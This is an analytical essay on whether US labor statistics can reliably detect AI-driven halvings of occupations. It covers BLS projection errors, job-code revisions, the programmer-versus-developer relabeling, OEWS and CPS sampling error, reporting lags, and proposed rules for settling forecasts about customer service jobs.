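BLS partly anticipated the collapse in employment of photographic process workers. In the mid-2000s its data contained no decline to extrapolate, but its economists adjusted their model anyway because digital cameras were already replacing film and the path to wide use was clear. They projected that employment would fall 23.6% from 2004 to 2014, but it fell 67%. Machovec and colleagues present the episode as an example of the method working, and the projection did get the direction right before any decline appeared in the data. But it implied that about 66,000 jobs would remain, and only 28,800 did.

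In the 2010s BLS faced a similar decision about self-driving trucks and made no adjustment, because it expected regulation and safety concerns to delay them. Employment of heavy truck drivers rose from about 1.7 million in 2012 to more than 2.2 million in 2023. Both judgments were sound, and both depended on whether the replacement was already in use.

| Occupation | Period | BLS projection | Actual |
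|---|---|---|---|
| Photographic process workers | 2004–2014 | −23.6% | −66.6% |
| Telemarketers | 2008–2018 | −11.1% | −50.9% |
| Computer programmers | 2008–2018 | −2.9% | −41.3% |
| Surgeons (except ophthalmologists) | 2008–2018 | +17.0% | −30.0% |
| Customer service representatives | 2008–2018 | +17.7% | +32.0% |

BLS then became more optimistic about telemarketers as their number was falling. In 2010, according to Atalay's *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?* (2020), it projected 7% growth over the next decade, but the number fell by almost half. Atalay also found that BLS underestimated the decline of communications equipment operators, a group that includes telephone operators.

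So a projected decline of a few percent doesn't rule out a halving. Handel's 26 occupations allow a crude test of how much it raises the odds. BLS expected six of them to shrink between 2008 and 2018. One halved (telemarketers), two lost over a quarter of their jobs (programmers and reporters), and three stayed about level or grew. Of the 20 that BLS expected to grow, none halved and one, surgeons, lost over a quarter. BLS now projects a decline for customer service too, of 5.3% over ten years. The sample is too small to treat one in six as a probability, but a projected decline does look like a warning sign, even when the projection greatly understates the loss.

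The errors aren't confined to declines. BLS projected 23% growth for data scientists, according to Heppner, and their number grew by 553%.

General measures of accuracy make the projections look a little better than they are. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2014 to 2024 reports that BLS correctly projected growth or decline for 86% of occupational groups, which matches 19 of the 22 major groups. Four of those groups shrank, so predicting growth for all 22 would have been right for 18, or 82%. Among detailed occupations, BLS did better in 475 cases and worse in 345 than a naive model that assumed every occupation would keep its share of employment. BLS's total error was about 7% smaller than the naive model's.

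The *Handbook* used to be even vaguer. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Assessing the 1988-2000 employment growth projections* (2003), the most pessimistic label in the 1990–91 edition, "decline," covered any decrease of 4% or more. An occupation expected to lose 5% of its jobs would have received the same label as one expected to disappear.

Maxim Massenkoff, an economist who has studied the *Handbook*'s record, judges it more favorably. The Indicator from Planet Money's *Which jobs are future-proofed?* (2026) reports his findings that the *Handbook* got the direction right about 70% of the time, and that the third of occupations with the best projections grew by 57% over two decades, compared with 12% for the bottom third. That is useful to someone choosing a career, but much less useful for predicting halvings, because even the bottom third grew on average, and a few collapses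 could be anywhere within it.

Outsiders who predicted collapses have a poor record too. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the deep learning methods behind modern AI, was very pessimistic about radiology jobs over the next five to ten years. An article in a leading radiology journal suggested that the specialty might soon disappear. The American Medical Association counted 36,493 radiologists treating patients in 2016 and 37,068 in 2019. Handel judged that any replacement by AI would be gradual and far from complete by 2026.

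Frey and Osborne's automation scores predicted changes in employment better than their 47% headline would suggest. Atalay compared them with the change in each occupation's share of employment between 2010 and 2019. The scores alone accounted for 18.5% of the variation in growth, and the BLS projections alone for 25.6%. Together they accounted for just over a third, so the scores added information that the projections lacked. A forecaster in 2010 would have done best to start from the BLS figure and lower it for occupations that looked easy to automate.

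## How changes in job codes create and hide collapses

Executive secretaries seemed to lose 800,000 jobs between 2009 and 2018, but most of that drop probably came from a change in their job code. The 2000 version of the SOC had a code for "executive secretaries and administrative assistants". The 2010 version narrowed it to executive secretaries and *executive* administrative assistants, and moved ordinary assistants to the code for other secretaries. An assistant who did the same work throughout would have counted as a lost job.

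### What a revision does to a count

Officials can split an occupation into two codes, merge it with another, redefine it, or just rename or renumber it. An occupation's count can also change between revisions if employers start using a different title for the same work. *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap*, by Xi Song and colleagues, describes how job titles get into OEWS. BLS sends large employers a form listing 50 to 225 occupations, depending on the industry, and they fill in how many people they have in each. Small employers write down job titles or tasks, and BLS staff choose the codes. The SOC is supposed to classify jobs by duties, but a manager who has renamed the company's programmers "software developers" may well count them as developers on the form.

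Suppose 100,000 people share a job code, and a revision leaves 60,000 of them under the old name and moves 40,000 to a new code. Nobody has lost a job, but the number of people counted under the old name falls by 40%. If the name had stayed with the smaller group, the fall would have been 60%, and the occupation would have appeared to suddenly lose more than half its jobs.

The two codes still add up to 100,000, so a forecaster who knows about the split can recover the old occupation by adding them together. It is harder to follow only the group that kept the name. That takes a *split ratio*, an estimate of the share of the old code's workers who already belonged to that group before the revision. If the true share is *t*, the analyst assumes *s*, and the group really shrinks to a fraction *g* of its old size, then

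measured fraction remaining = *g* × *t* / *s*.

In the table, the group really falls by 45%, from 60,000 to 33,000.

| Assumed share of the old code | Assumed starting number | Measured fall |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (split ignored) | 100,000 | 67% |
| 70% | 70,000 | 53% |
| 60% (correct) | 60,000 | 45% |
| 50% | 50,000 | 34% |

An error of ten percentage points in the ratio can make an occupation appear to have lost half its jobs when it hasn't, or make a 45% loss look like a loss of a third.

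Merging codes tends to hide collapses. Suppose officials combine an occupation of 100,000 jobs with one of 300,000, and the smaller one then halves while the larger stays level. The merged code falls from 400,000 to 350,000, or 12.5%. An analyst who divides the merged count in the old proportions will assign 87,500 jobs to the smaller occupation and report a 12.5% fall for it too. Nobody can recover the halving from the merged total alone. So when Metaculus converts later figures back to the 2025 codes, the result will be exact where officials only split a code, but an estimate where they merged codes.

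### Breaks in the employer survey

Each figure in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' (BLS) *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics* (OEWS) combines three years of survey answers, so a new list of job codes takes three years to replace the old one completely. In the meantime, BLS publishes *hybrid* figures, which use some combined categories that are in neither list. OEWS also gives a history of these changes.

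| Estimates for | What changed |
|---|---|
| 1999 | BLS replaced the survey's own list of occupations with the SOC |
| May 2010 and May 2011 | Hybrid of the 2000 and 2010 SOC |
| May 2012 | First figures entirely on the 2010 SOC |
| May 2017 | BLS replaced 21 detailed occupations with broader categories |
| May 2019 and May 2020 | Hybrid of the 2010 and 2018 SOC, with some further merging |
| May 2021 | First figures entirely on the 2018 SOC, and a new estimation method |

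BLS made the 2017 changes because employers' answers often didn't contain enough detail to tell similar occupations apart. According to BLS research, the estimation method it introduced in 2021 produces better estimates, but the last of the new codes took effect the same year. A jump between May 2020 and May 2021 could therefore come from the codes, the method or the pandemic.

According to a list published by Chmura, a labor data firm, BLS gave 57 occupations new code numbers in May 2019, split 7 and merged 44 others into 21. The splits did little harm, because BLS kept collecting data only for the two halves combined. But someone who matched the May 2018 and May 2019 tables by code number would find that more than 100 occupations, or about one in eight, had vanished. That is about twenty times as many as seem to have halved in a typical five-year window between 2009 and 2018.

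Matching occupations by title is safer, but titles change too. Court reporters became "court reporters and simultaneous captioners", and the category for database administrators added database architects, but Chmura lists both as one-to-one changes.

The merged codes included several occupations that forecasters care about. BLS merged computer operators, whose number had already halved twice, into "computer occupations, all other". A bet made in 2015 that their number would halve again by 2020 would have had no figure to settle it. BLS also combined taxi drivers with school bus drivers, and reporters with broadcast news analysts.

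Moving an occupation between major groups can also distort those groups' totals. In 2019 BLS moved stock clerks, an occupation with two million jobs, from office and administrative support to transportation and material moving. Office support has 17.8 million jobs today, so the move alone made the group look about a tenth smaller.

### Breaks in the household survey

The CPS uses the Census Bureau's own occupation codes, which are based on the SOC but less detailed. The number of categories for computing work grew from three in 1970 to twelve by 2010, according to the Census Bureau's *Occupations in Information Technology*. So when today's programmers are compared with those of several decades ago, the earlier count probably includes people whose work now has its own code.

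Breaks can also appear when the codes stay the same. In *AI and Coder Employment* (2026), Crane and Soto of the Federal Reserve note that each January the CPS adopts new population figures without revising the earlier data, which leaves a jump in the series. CPS job growth has also diverged from employers' payroll records. Between March 2023 and March 2024, total employment grew by 0.3% in the CPS and by 1.2% in the payroll survey. Crane and Soto corrected for this by multiplying each occupation's share of CPS jobs by the payroll total. Without that step, job growth in many occupations would have falsely appeared to slow after the pandemic.

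A person's code can also change when their job doesn't. Households take part for four months, drop out for eight and return for four more. Trained staff assign an occupation from scratch in the first and fifth interviews and usually carry the previous code forward in the other months. People often answer for others in their household, so a description like "works with computers" one year might become "writes software" the next.

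### Programmers and software developers

Computer programmers are the best-known case of a recent collapse that may partly be a change of label. In March 2025 the Washington Post reported that their employment had fallen to its lowest level since 1980. *Employment for computer programmers in the U.S. has plummeted to its lowest* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that the 12-month average in the CPS had dropped by 27.5% in about two years. At that pace the occupation would halve in a little over four years. Over the same period, the number of software developers fell by only 0.3%, according to Vice.

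On paper, developers work out what a program should do and design it, and programmers turn the design into code. The headline in the newsletter AI in Business, *Programmers Are Either Disappearing, or Being Called Something Else*, gives the two possible explanations for the fall in programmer jobs.

The line between programmers and developers is blurred. According to the BLS career guide reproduced in the appendix to *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap*, their duties overlap in some businesses. Programmers who gain experience may also become developers.

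Crane and Soto also read how people described their own work in a 2018 Census Bureau survey that uses the same codes. Some people who wrote "computer programming" were coded as programmers, and others who wrote the same words were coded as developers. The staff who assigned the codes also saw job titles, which may explain the difference. Crane and Soto then trained a model to recognize descriptions of programming, and it ranked developers near the top of all occupations, behind only a few small ones with very few responses.

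By Crane and Soto's figures, there were nearly five developers for every programmer in 2022, so reclassifying a few people has a much larger percentage effect on programmers than on developers. If all the missing programmers had been relabeled as developers, they would have added only about 6% to the number of developers. But that number didn't rise, so in that case about as many developers must have left the occupation. Relabeling could explain why the loss shows up among programmers, but not why the two occupations together shrank by about 5%.

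| Group in the CPS | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers, 12-month average | About two years to early 2025 | −27.5% |
| Developers | The same | −0.3% |
| Programmers and developers together | The same | about −5% |
| Programmers, full-time employees | 2022 to 2024 | −23% |
| Programmers, full-time employees | 2022 to 2025 | −17% |
| All "coders", as Crane and Soto define them | Since November 2022 | about +1% a year |

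According to *Employed full time*, a table in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database, the occupation had 689,000 full-time employees in 2000, 422,000 in 2022, 325,000 in 2024 and 352,000 in 2025. It had therefore lost more than half its full-time jobs by 2024, but slightly less than half by 2025. A long-running bet on whether the occupation would halve would have had a different winner depending on which of those two years was used to settle it. The two years differ by only 27,000 jobs, and sampling error could explain much of that difference in a category this small.

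Employers report far fewer programmers than households do. BLS's career guide, which relies mainly on the OEWS employer survey, gives 185,700 programming jobs in 2020, including the self-employed. The CPS, a household survey, found 388,000 counting only full-time employees. About 200,000 people who seem to be programmers from household responses are therefore either classified differently by their employers or missing from the employer survey. This gap is bigger than the loss of programming jobs that made headlines. The long decline in programmers in the employer data has also not spread to computing as a whole. Miano (2026), in *More H-1Bs than There Are Computer Jobs*, an article from a group that campaigns for lower immigration, reports that computer jobs in the BLS figures rose by 41,060 in the year to May 2025.

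*Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (Bessen 2026) reports a record 2.5 million developers in February 2026, more than 400,000 above the 2022 level. The number of full-time programmers fell by 70,000 between 2022 and 2025. Even if all of them had become developers, that would account for only about a sixth of the growth in developers. Based on the available counts, relabeling could have caused anywhere from none to all of the decline in programmers, and only a survey that followed individual workers could narrow that range.

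Relabeling was not the only change in this kind of work, though. Crane and Soto put programmers, developers and several similar occupations into one group of "coders", so a move from one title to another within the group doesn't affect the total. The number of coders grew by almost 5% a year before ChatGPT and has grown by about 1% a year since. Part of the slowdown came from the industries that employ coders. After allowing for that, growth was still about 3 percentage points a year lower, which adds up to roughly 500,000 fewer coder jobs than Crane and Soto would have expected. They warn against reading this as 500,000 jobs destroyed by AI, because some of those people would have found other work, and some may now use their coding skills in jobs outside the group, such as management. A 2022 change in the tax treatment of software development may also have contributed to the slowdown. A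 forecaster who saw only the programmers' figures would conclude that an occupation was collapsing, even though the group as a whole was still growing, though much more slowly than before.

### How researchers repair the record

Researchers who need a long series have several ways around the breaks, and each one hides some real collapses.

The most common approach is to translate every year's codes into a single list. IPUMS, a data archive that many economists use, does this for the CPS by converting each year to a version of the 2010 Census codes. Song and colleagues needed five steps to match BLS's figures to that list. In some cases they treated codes that differed only in the last digit as the same occupation, and they used one version of the SOC to fill gaps in another. IPUMS also merges some occupations to make them comparable over time, such as supervisors of retail and of non-retail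 sales workers. If only the number of retail supervisors halved, the merged occupation would shrink by less than half. New occupations also have to be assigned to categories on the old list, where their growth can hide a decline in other jobs.

Coarser groups avoid the need for split ratios. When Crane and Soto linked several versions of the industry codes, they combined any codes that officials had split or merged rather than guess how to divide them. They grouped coders in a similar way, which can hide a collapse. Programmer jobs fell by 27.5%, but the combined group with developers fell by only about 5%, and it would have fallen by only 17% even if every programmer job had disappeared. When Crane and Soto made their group of coders a quarter larger or smaller, most estimates still showed a slowdown, but about half were no longer statistically significant.

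A third method is to throw out changes that look impossible. Song and colleagues drop any occupation whose employment changes by more than 400% between two editions of BLS's career guide, two years apart, to reduce the effect of new definitions and codes. An occupation can't lose more than 100% of its jobs, so the rule can remove only false booms, in which employment appears to grow more than fivefold, and it leaves every false collapse in the data. That matters less for a study of where workers go than it would for a count of occupations that lost half their jobs.

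A matching rule for falls could drop any occupation that lost more than half its jobs in two years. The fastest well-documented decline in OEWS, among telephone operators after 2009, averaged about 15% a year, or 28% over two years, so the rule would keep every well-documented decline that went at a steady pace. It would drop executive secretaries if their fall happened all at once. But using this rule means assuming that future collapses will be no faster than past ones, which people who expect AI to break with history deny.

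The commercial data firm Lightcast explains in its *OES Time Series Data Overview* how it turns OEWS into a continuous series, even though BLS advises against using the survey this way. Besides the published changes, Lightcast found "hidden methodology shifts", which are unannounced changes in how BLS runs the survey that cause large, unexplained jumps. Lightcast smooths outliers to fit established trends. This removes errors, but it could also make a real sudden collapse look like a gradual decline, and customers couldn't detect this from the finished series.

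### How many recorded halvings are coding changes

Nobody seems to have measured what share of recorded halvings come from changes in job codes. Counting how many coincide with a revision would not tell us, because most five-year and ten-year windows include one. OEWS used the 2000 SOC from 1999 to May 2009, and since then BLS has changed some categories in every five-year period with published figures. Of the 22 five-year windows that began between 1999 and 2020, 16 include at least one of the changes in the table of breaks above. Of the 17 ten-year windows, only 1999 to 2009 includes none.

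Each revision leaves most occupations unchanged, so a better test would compare occupations rather than years. A researcher could use BLS's published crosswalks to mark every occupation that officials had split, merged or redefined, and measure how much more often those occupations lost half their jobs than the rest did. For each marked occupation that halved, the researcher could then check whether the fall came in the year of the change and whether a neighboring code gained a similar number of jobs at the same time. The data are all public. The test would still miss relabeling by employers, which can happen in any year. Detecting that would require staff to code a sample of jobs twice, once from the employer's description and once from the worker's.

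The only evidence is rough and comes from the six occupations that CommercialCafe discusses. Executive secretaries, the only probable coding change among them, account for about nine-tenths of the jobs that the six supposedly lost. Six cases are too few to give a rate, but coding errors can distort counts of lost jobs much more than counts of collapsed occupations, because redefining a large occupation can move hundreds of thousands of jobs at once. This matters for customer service because the record contains no real halvings of occupations that size, and a change in job codes could easily produce a false one.

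### The 2028 revision

The next revision of the SOC will fall inside most current forecast windows. It began in June 2024, when the Office of Management and Budget asked for public comments in *Statistical Policy Directive No. 10 Standard Occupational Classification (SOC)* (2024). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2028 SOC Revision* schedules the final list for release in 2027 and for use by agencies starting in 2028. A second notice with the committee's recommendations must come before the final list, but the schedule gives no date for it. In September 2025 the committee was still reviewing comments on the first notice, according to the Bureau's *Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) System Update*.

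Past revisions suggest two possible timetables for OEWS. BLS began publishing hybrid figures for the 2010 revision in 2010, but it waited until 2019 to begin publishing them for the 2018 list, which became final in November 2017.

| If BLS follows | Hybrid figures | First figures entirely on the new codes |
|---|---|---|
| The 2010 timetable | May 2028 and May 2029 | May 2030 |
| The 2018 timetable | May 2029 and May 2030 | May 2031 |

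The May 2030 count that would settle a five-year forecast from May 2025 will not rely entirely on the 2018 job codes. A window from May 2022 to May 2027 would avoid the next code revision, as would one ending in May 2028 if BLS follows the timetable it used for the 2018 codes. Forecasts for 2035, such as those on Metaculus, will span the whole transition.

The effect on a given occupation depends on what the committee decides. The first notice proposed keeping the existing major groups. It invited comment on changing or combining some detailed occupations, including public safety telecommunicators, who answer emergency calls, and on adding new ones, such as care workers. The legal news site JD Supra also mentions a proposal to combine production occupations, which would hide further declines in factory jobs, already the source of many of the recorded halvings. None of the named proposals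 concerns customer service representatives. But the final list will not appear until about halfway through Forrester's window, so forecasters who write their rules before then will have to specify what happens if that occupation's code, 43-4051, changes.

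## Sampling error and how large a category must be

Sampling error can also halve an occupation's published count when the job codes stay the same and nobody loses a job. OEWS surveys a sample of employers, and a different sample would have produced a different count. For a very small occupation, the difference can be large enough to look like a collapse. It is negligible for customer service, where the bigger problem is that each figure combines three years of survey responses, which can keep a real collapse out of the statistics for a year or more.

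### How OEWS makes an estimate

BLS knows roughly how many people each workplace employs, because the law requires employers to report that number to their state's unemployment insurance system. It doesn't know what those people do, so in its OEWS survey it asks a sample of employers for their *staffing pattern*, meaning how their workers divide among occupations, and applies the answers to the employment totals.

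According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics May 2025 Survey Methods*, the survey covers about 8.8 million workplaces. For the May 2025 figures, BLS sampled about 1.1 million of them and contacted them in six half-yearly batches, or *panels*, from November 2022 to May 2025. It picks the largest employers once in every three-year cycle and is more likely to pick smaller ones if they have more staff, so the sampled workplaces employ about 55% of all workers. About 1,063,000 of the sampled workplaces were still in business and within the survey's scope, and 704,000 of those responded.

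Many employers used to sort their own workers using a printed list of occupations. Since November 2017, BLS has asked employers for job titles and duties instead, and survey staff assign the occupation codes.

*Model-based estimates for the Occupational Employment Statistics program*, by Dey, Piccone and Miller, describes the method that turns these answers into national figures. BLS adopted it, under the name MB3, with the May 2021 estimates. If a workplace responded and its industry, area and headcount still roughly match its payroll records, BLS uses the workplace's own staffing pattern and scales it to the current payroll headcount. The headcount matches if the number the workplace gave is within 50% of the payroll figure or within five jobs of it.

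More than nine in ten workplaces, most of them small, don't meet that test or never took part. BLS assigns each of them the average staffing pattern of about ten similar workplaces that responded, called donors. It scores every possible donor by multiplying five numbers between 0 and 1, for size, industry, ownership, location and the age of the response. A different detailed industry cuts a donor's score to a quarter, and so does a different state. If a donor's response is *p* panels old, BLS multiplies its score by 1 − *p*/6, so the newest responses count in full and the oldest count for a sixth.

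BLS illustrates this with an invented jewelry store with 21 employees that did not answer the survey. Eight of its ten donors have retail salespeople in a particular pay band, and the weighted average gives the store 3.695 such workers. Fractional counts are unrealistic for a single store, but they add up to sensible totals across millions of workplaces.

To measure how much the result depends on which employers were sampled, BLS draws 300 new samples from the original one, allowing the same workplace to appear more than once, and repeats the whole calculation for each. The *standard error* is the typical spread of the 300 results, and the *relative standard error* (RSE) is the standard error divided by the estimate. In BLS's example, an occupation with 5,000 jobs and an RSE of 2% has a standard error of 100 jobs, and there is a 90% chance that the true number is between 4,840 and 5,160.

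The RSE doesn't cover mistakes that a new sample would repeat, such as employers misunderstanding the question or staff choosing the wrong code, and BLS has no measure of those mistakes.

### How noisy the counts are

Interpreters and translators are a mid-sized occupation. BLS counted 51,560 of them in May 2023, with an RSE of 2.7%, and 52,170 two years earlier, with an RSE of 2.9%. The fall of about 1% is much smaller than the RSE of either count, so we can't tell from these counts whether the occupation grew or shrank while machine translation was improving. The BLS report *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* lists only 18,600 jobs in the occupation, with an RSE of 3.3%.

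Sampling error tends to shrink with the square root of the number of people counted, so an occupation four times as large has about half the RSE. The table applies this rule to the 2.7% RSE for interpreters to estimate the RSE for occupations of other sizes.

| Occupation | Jobs, May 2025 | Estimated RSE |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | 2,595,750 | 0.4% |
| Computer programmers | 92,230 | 2% |
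| Mathematicians | 2,030 | 14% |
| Farm labor contractors | 310 | 35% |

These are rough numbers. The same rule gives an RSE of 4.5% for interpreters in 2002, well above the published 3.3%, although BLS used a different method then. An occupation found mostly in large workplaces will have a smaller error than its size suggests, because BLS surveys all the largest employers over three years. But even if the true RSE for customer service were three times our estimate, it would be little more than 1%.

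Sampling error is also too small to explain the collapses of small occupations in Handel's tally. Those occupations averaged roughly 24,000 jobs each, and by the same rule the RSE at that size would be about 4%. The data for the starting year, 1999, were unusually weak. The California Employment Development Department's *OEWS Wages* explains that, after the switch to the SOC that year, some occupations' wage estimates used only one year of answers instead of three. If the same was true of the job counts, the RSE might have been 7%, which is still far too little to make a stable occupation look as if it had lost 73% of its jobs. The falls were either real or the result of coding.

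The CPS is much noisier for detailed occupations because it interviews far fewer people. It samples about 60,000 households a month, and roughly two-thirds respond. Households rotate in and out, so a year's interviews cover about three times as many households as a single month's, and the year's sample includes about one worker in 1,100. An occupation with 100,000 workers would have about 90 people in that sample. The random error in a count of 90 is about √90, or 9.5, which is an RSE of a little over 10%. The true error is probably somewhat larger because the CPS picks households in clusters.

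The BLS publication minimum for these figures does little to protect forecasters from sampling error. The annual CPS table of detailed occupations omits the percentages of women and of racial and ethnic groups when an occupation has fewer than 50,000 workers, but it still gives the total number of workers, even for occupations with only a few thousand.

The CPS count of full-time programmers rose from 325,000 in 2024 to 352,000 in 2025. Each figure has an RSE of almost 6%, so the change between them has a standard deviation of about 8%, the same size as the rise. Sampling error alone would produce a change that large in about one year in three, or slightly less often because some households take part in both years. Sampling error could therefore have decided the bet on whether the number of programmers had halved since 2000.

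### When noise alone looks like a collapse

Suppose an occupation doesn't change at all between two dates, and each count has the same RSE, *r*. It is easiest to work with the logarithm of the ratio between the two counts, because the errors then simply add. Each count contributes an error with a standard deviation of about *r*. If the two errors are independent, the log ratio has a standard deviation of about *r*√2. A halving is a log ratio of ln(0.5) = −0.693. The chance of a false halving is therefore the chance that a bell curve falls at least

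0.693 / (*r*√2)

standard deviations below its center. With an RSE of 30%, that is 1.63 standard deviations, which happens about 5% of the time.

If the occupation has really shrunk to a fraction *g* of its old size, noise has to account for only the rest of a measured halving, so 0.693 becomes 0.693 + ln(*g*). For a true fall of 35%, *g* is 0.65 and the distance is 0.262. The table shows the chance that the counts record a halving, with the approximate size at which each RSE occurs.

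| RSE | Size in OEWS | Size in CPS | No real change | True fall of 35% | True fall of 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 42,000 | 1.2 million | never | never | 1% |
| 5% | 15,000 | 440,000 | never | 0.01% | 9% |
| 10% | 3,800 | 110,000 | almost never | 3% | 25% |
| 20% | 940 | 27,500 | 0.7% | 18% | 37% |
| 30% | 420 | 12,000 | 5% | 27% | 41% |

In OEWS, sampling error can make a stable occupation appear to lose half its jobs only if it has a few hundred jobs, or perhaps a thousand. In the CPS, this can happen to occupations with tens of thousands of workers. The figures for large RSEs depend on the shape of the error distribution. If the errors follow a bell curve in headcounts rather than in logarithms, the chance that a stable occupation appears to lose half its jobs is 1.3% at an RSE of 20% and 7% at 30%.

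The greater risk of wrongly recording a halving comes from occupations that have really lost a third or more of their jobs, because there are many of them. Handel found 58 occupations that shrank by between 30% and 50% per decade, almost three times as many as halved. A small sampling error can make such an occupation appear to have halved, and the more of them a forecaster watches, the more likely this is to happen to at least one. Mistaking a 45% loss for a halving is less serious than mistaking noise for a collapse, since a 45% loss is still severe, but it can change who wins a bet.

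Noise can also hide a real halving. With an RSE of 10%, an occupation that has lost 55% of its jobs will appear to have lost less than half about 23% of the time.

The formula assumes that the errors at the two dates are independent. This is reasonable for OEWS releases at least three years apart, because they share no survey panels. Releases one year apart share four of their six panels, so the change between them is less noisy than the formula implies.

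### Why a real collapse takes years to appear

OEWS keeps sampling error low by combining three years of answers, but this also makes it slow to show a sudden change. Suppose every US employer dismissed half its customer service representatives in June, just after the May panel. If BLS simply averaged its six panels, the next May's figure would combine two panels from after the change with four from before it, so it would show a fall of 17%, a third of the true 50%. The following year's figure would show a fall of 33%, and the third year's would show the full 50%.

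The model-based method reduces the delay because it gives newer donors more weight. If a workplace had equally good donors from all six panels, the two newest would supply 52% of the weight and the four newest 86%. The overnight halving would then appear as a fall of 26%, then 43%, then 50%. In industries with plenty of similar workplaces, the ten best donors would mostly be recent, and the figures would catch up even faster. But BLS doesn't apply these weights to workplaces it represents with their own answers, which may be up to two and a half years old. The sample covers 55% of employment and about two-thirds of it responds, so those workplaces might have about a third of all jobs.

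| Release after an overnight halving | Simple three-year average | Modeled workplaces | Two-thirds modeled, one-third own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −17% | −26% | −23% |
| Second | −33% | −43% | −40% |
| Third | −50% | −50% | −50% |

The table assumes that total employment at the workplaces stays the same. If the people who lose their jobs leave the payroll, the method can detect some of the loss immediately. How much it detects depends on where they worked.

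Forrester's model contact center cuts its staff from 1,191 to 504 and its representatives from 1,000 to 200. If it answered the survey before the cuts, the headcount it reported is more than twice its current payroll figure, so BLS stops using its answer directly and finds donors of about its new size. If the donors also answered before their staffing changed, about 84% of their staff are representatives, and BLS estimates that the center has 423 representatives. The estimate falls by 58%, while the actual number falls by 80%.

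Suppose an insurance office with 1,000 staff, 100 of them representatives, also cuts its representatives by 80%. Its payroll falls to 920, well within the 50% limit, so BLS keeps the old staffing pattern, scales it down by 8%, and records 92 representatives instead of 20. The error lasts until the office answers the survey again. BLS acknowledges that the method assumes staffing patterns change slowly, and that when they don't, the estimates become a moving average over three years. A sudden collapse caused by AI would break the assumption of slow change.

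Slower declines also show up late. Suppose the number of representatives falls by a steady 12.9% a year from May 2025, so that exactly half remain in May 2030. A simple average of six panels would show a fall of only 40%, and the newer weights would show about 44%. The starting figure would also be slightly too high, because the occupation was already shrinking before 2025, and this would narrow the gap by a few points. Someone who had correctly forecast a halving by May 2030 would still probably lose the bet.

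A change in method can also make figures from different years hard to compare. The Bureau of Labor Statistics recalculated its 2015 to 2020 figures with the new method and released them for research, according to its *New estimation methodology*. Those figures are the right starting point for any window that begins before 2021 and ends after it.

### Setting a minimum size

A reasonable rule for forecasts settled using OEWS would require at least 50,000 jobs and an RSE of no more than 5% in the starting release, and a measured fall of at least half in two consecutive releases.

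The cap on the RSE must apply only to the starting count. An occupation that falls from 50,000 jobs to 5,000 will end with an RSE of perhaps 9%, so a 5% cap at both ends would exclude it because it had lost so many jobs. That 9% error is too small to matter, since the true count would have to be five times the estimate to reach half the starting level.

At 50,000 jobs, the RSE cap will rarely exclude anything in OEWS, because the typical RSE is already below 3%. Sampling error alone would justify a lower minimum. The better reason for choosing 50,000 is to limit the effect of errors that BLS can't measure. If one large employer changes how it describes 5,000 workers, that can halve an occupation of 10,000 but shrinks one of 50,000 by only 10%. BLS may also withhold a figure to protect an employer's confidentiality or because the estimate is poor, and it doesn't say which. If that happened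 to a small occupation at the end of the window, there would be no figure to settle the bet.

The cap would matter much more in the Current Population Survey (CPS), where an occupation needs about 440,000 workers to reach a relative standard error (RSE) of 5%. That rules out most detailed occupations. Even a 10% cap would require about 110,000 workers.

Requiring a halving to appear in two consecutive releases gives only limited protection against sampling error, because the releases share four of their six panels and use the same starting figure. At an RSE of 30%, requiring the second release cuts the chance of a false halving from 5% to about 3%. Waiting three years for an entirely new set of answers would cut it to just over 1%. The requirement helps more against mistakes that last a single year, and in surveys such as the CPS, where one year's figure can swing back the next. It would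 have left the bet on full-time programmers unsettled in 2024, and the 2025 figure would then have shown that the occupation had not quite halved. The requirement delays settlement by a year, but a real decline that is still under way should look larger by then as older answers drop out of the average.

The table shows how many occupations each of three minimum sizes would exclude in the four major groups that cover managers, business and finance, computing and mathematics, and architecture and engineering. According to BLS, these groups had 29.5 million jobs in 126 occupations in May 2025, excluding legislators. The last column gives the chance that OEWS records a halving when an occupation starts exactly at the minimum size and actually loses 45% of its jobs.

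| Minimum jobs | Occupations left | Share of the groups' jobs | Chance that a 45% fall reads as a halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 118 | 99.9% | 18% |
| 50,000 | 84 | 97% | 2% |
| 100,000 | 60 | 91% | 0.2% |

These groups have fewer small occupations than the economy as a whole. About half of the 669 occupations that Handel followed had fewer than 50,000 jobs in 1999, and about a sixth had more than 250,000. A bell curve fitted to the logarithms of those sizes suggests that, of the 830 or so categories in OEWS today, roughly 700 would meet a minimum of 10,000 jobs, 410 a minimum of 50,000 and 270 a minimum of 100,000. Those categories would have over 99%, 94% and 87% of all jobs, respectively. The curve somewhat underestimates the number of large occupations, since it implies about 60 with more than 470,000 jobs and BLS counted 79 in 2019.

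A minimum of 100,000 jobs is too strict because it excludes computer programmers (92,230 jobs), tax preparers (76,480), web developers (70,190) and credit analysts (64,390), all of whom do work that people expect AI to take over. It would also have excluded three of the six best-documented declines, those of telephone operators, photographic process workers, and drilling and boring machine operators. A minimum of 50,000 would have included all six, though telephone operators would have qualified by only 820 jobs.

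The minimum should apply once, at the start, to produce a named list of eligible occupations. Surveyors had 50,830 jobs in May 2025 and budget analysts had 47,160. Each estimate has a margin of error of about 2,700 jobs, so a different sample could have changed which of them met the minimum. If the list changed with every release, occupations near the minimum would drop out just as they started to shrink.

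A large category can still be unsuitable. Five of the 60 largest categories in the four groups are catch-alls, such as "managers, all other" and "computer occupations, all other". They grow or shrink whenever officials move an occupation in or out, as happened with computer operators, and people who forecast the effects of AI don't have them in mind.

### Small occupations and baskets

A minimum size would leave out the small, single-task occupations where AI may cause collapses first. A minimum of 50,000 jobs would have excluded up to two-thirds of the collapses in Handel's tally. A forecaster who tracks only large occupations might see no collapses for years and miss the early warning from a dozen small occupations disappearing.

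Few workers would be involved. In the four groups above, the 42 occupations with fewer than 50,000 jobs have 847,000 jobs between them, less than 3% of the total. That matters for measuring harm to workers, but not for learning early whether AI can collapse an occupation at all.

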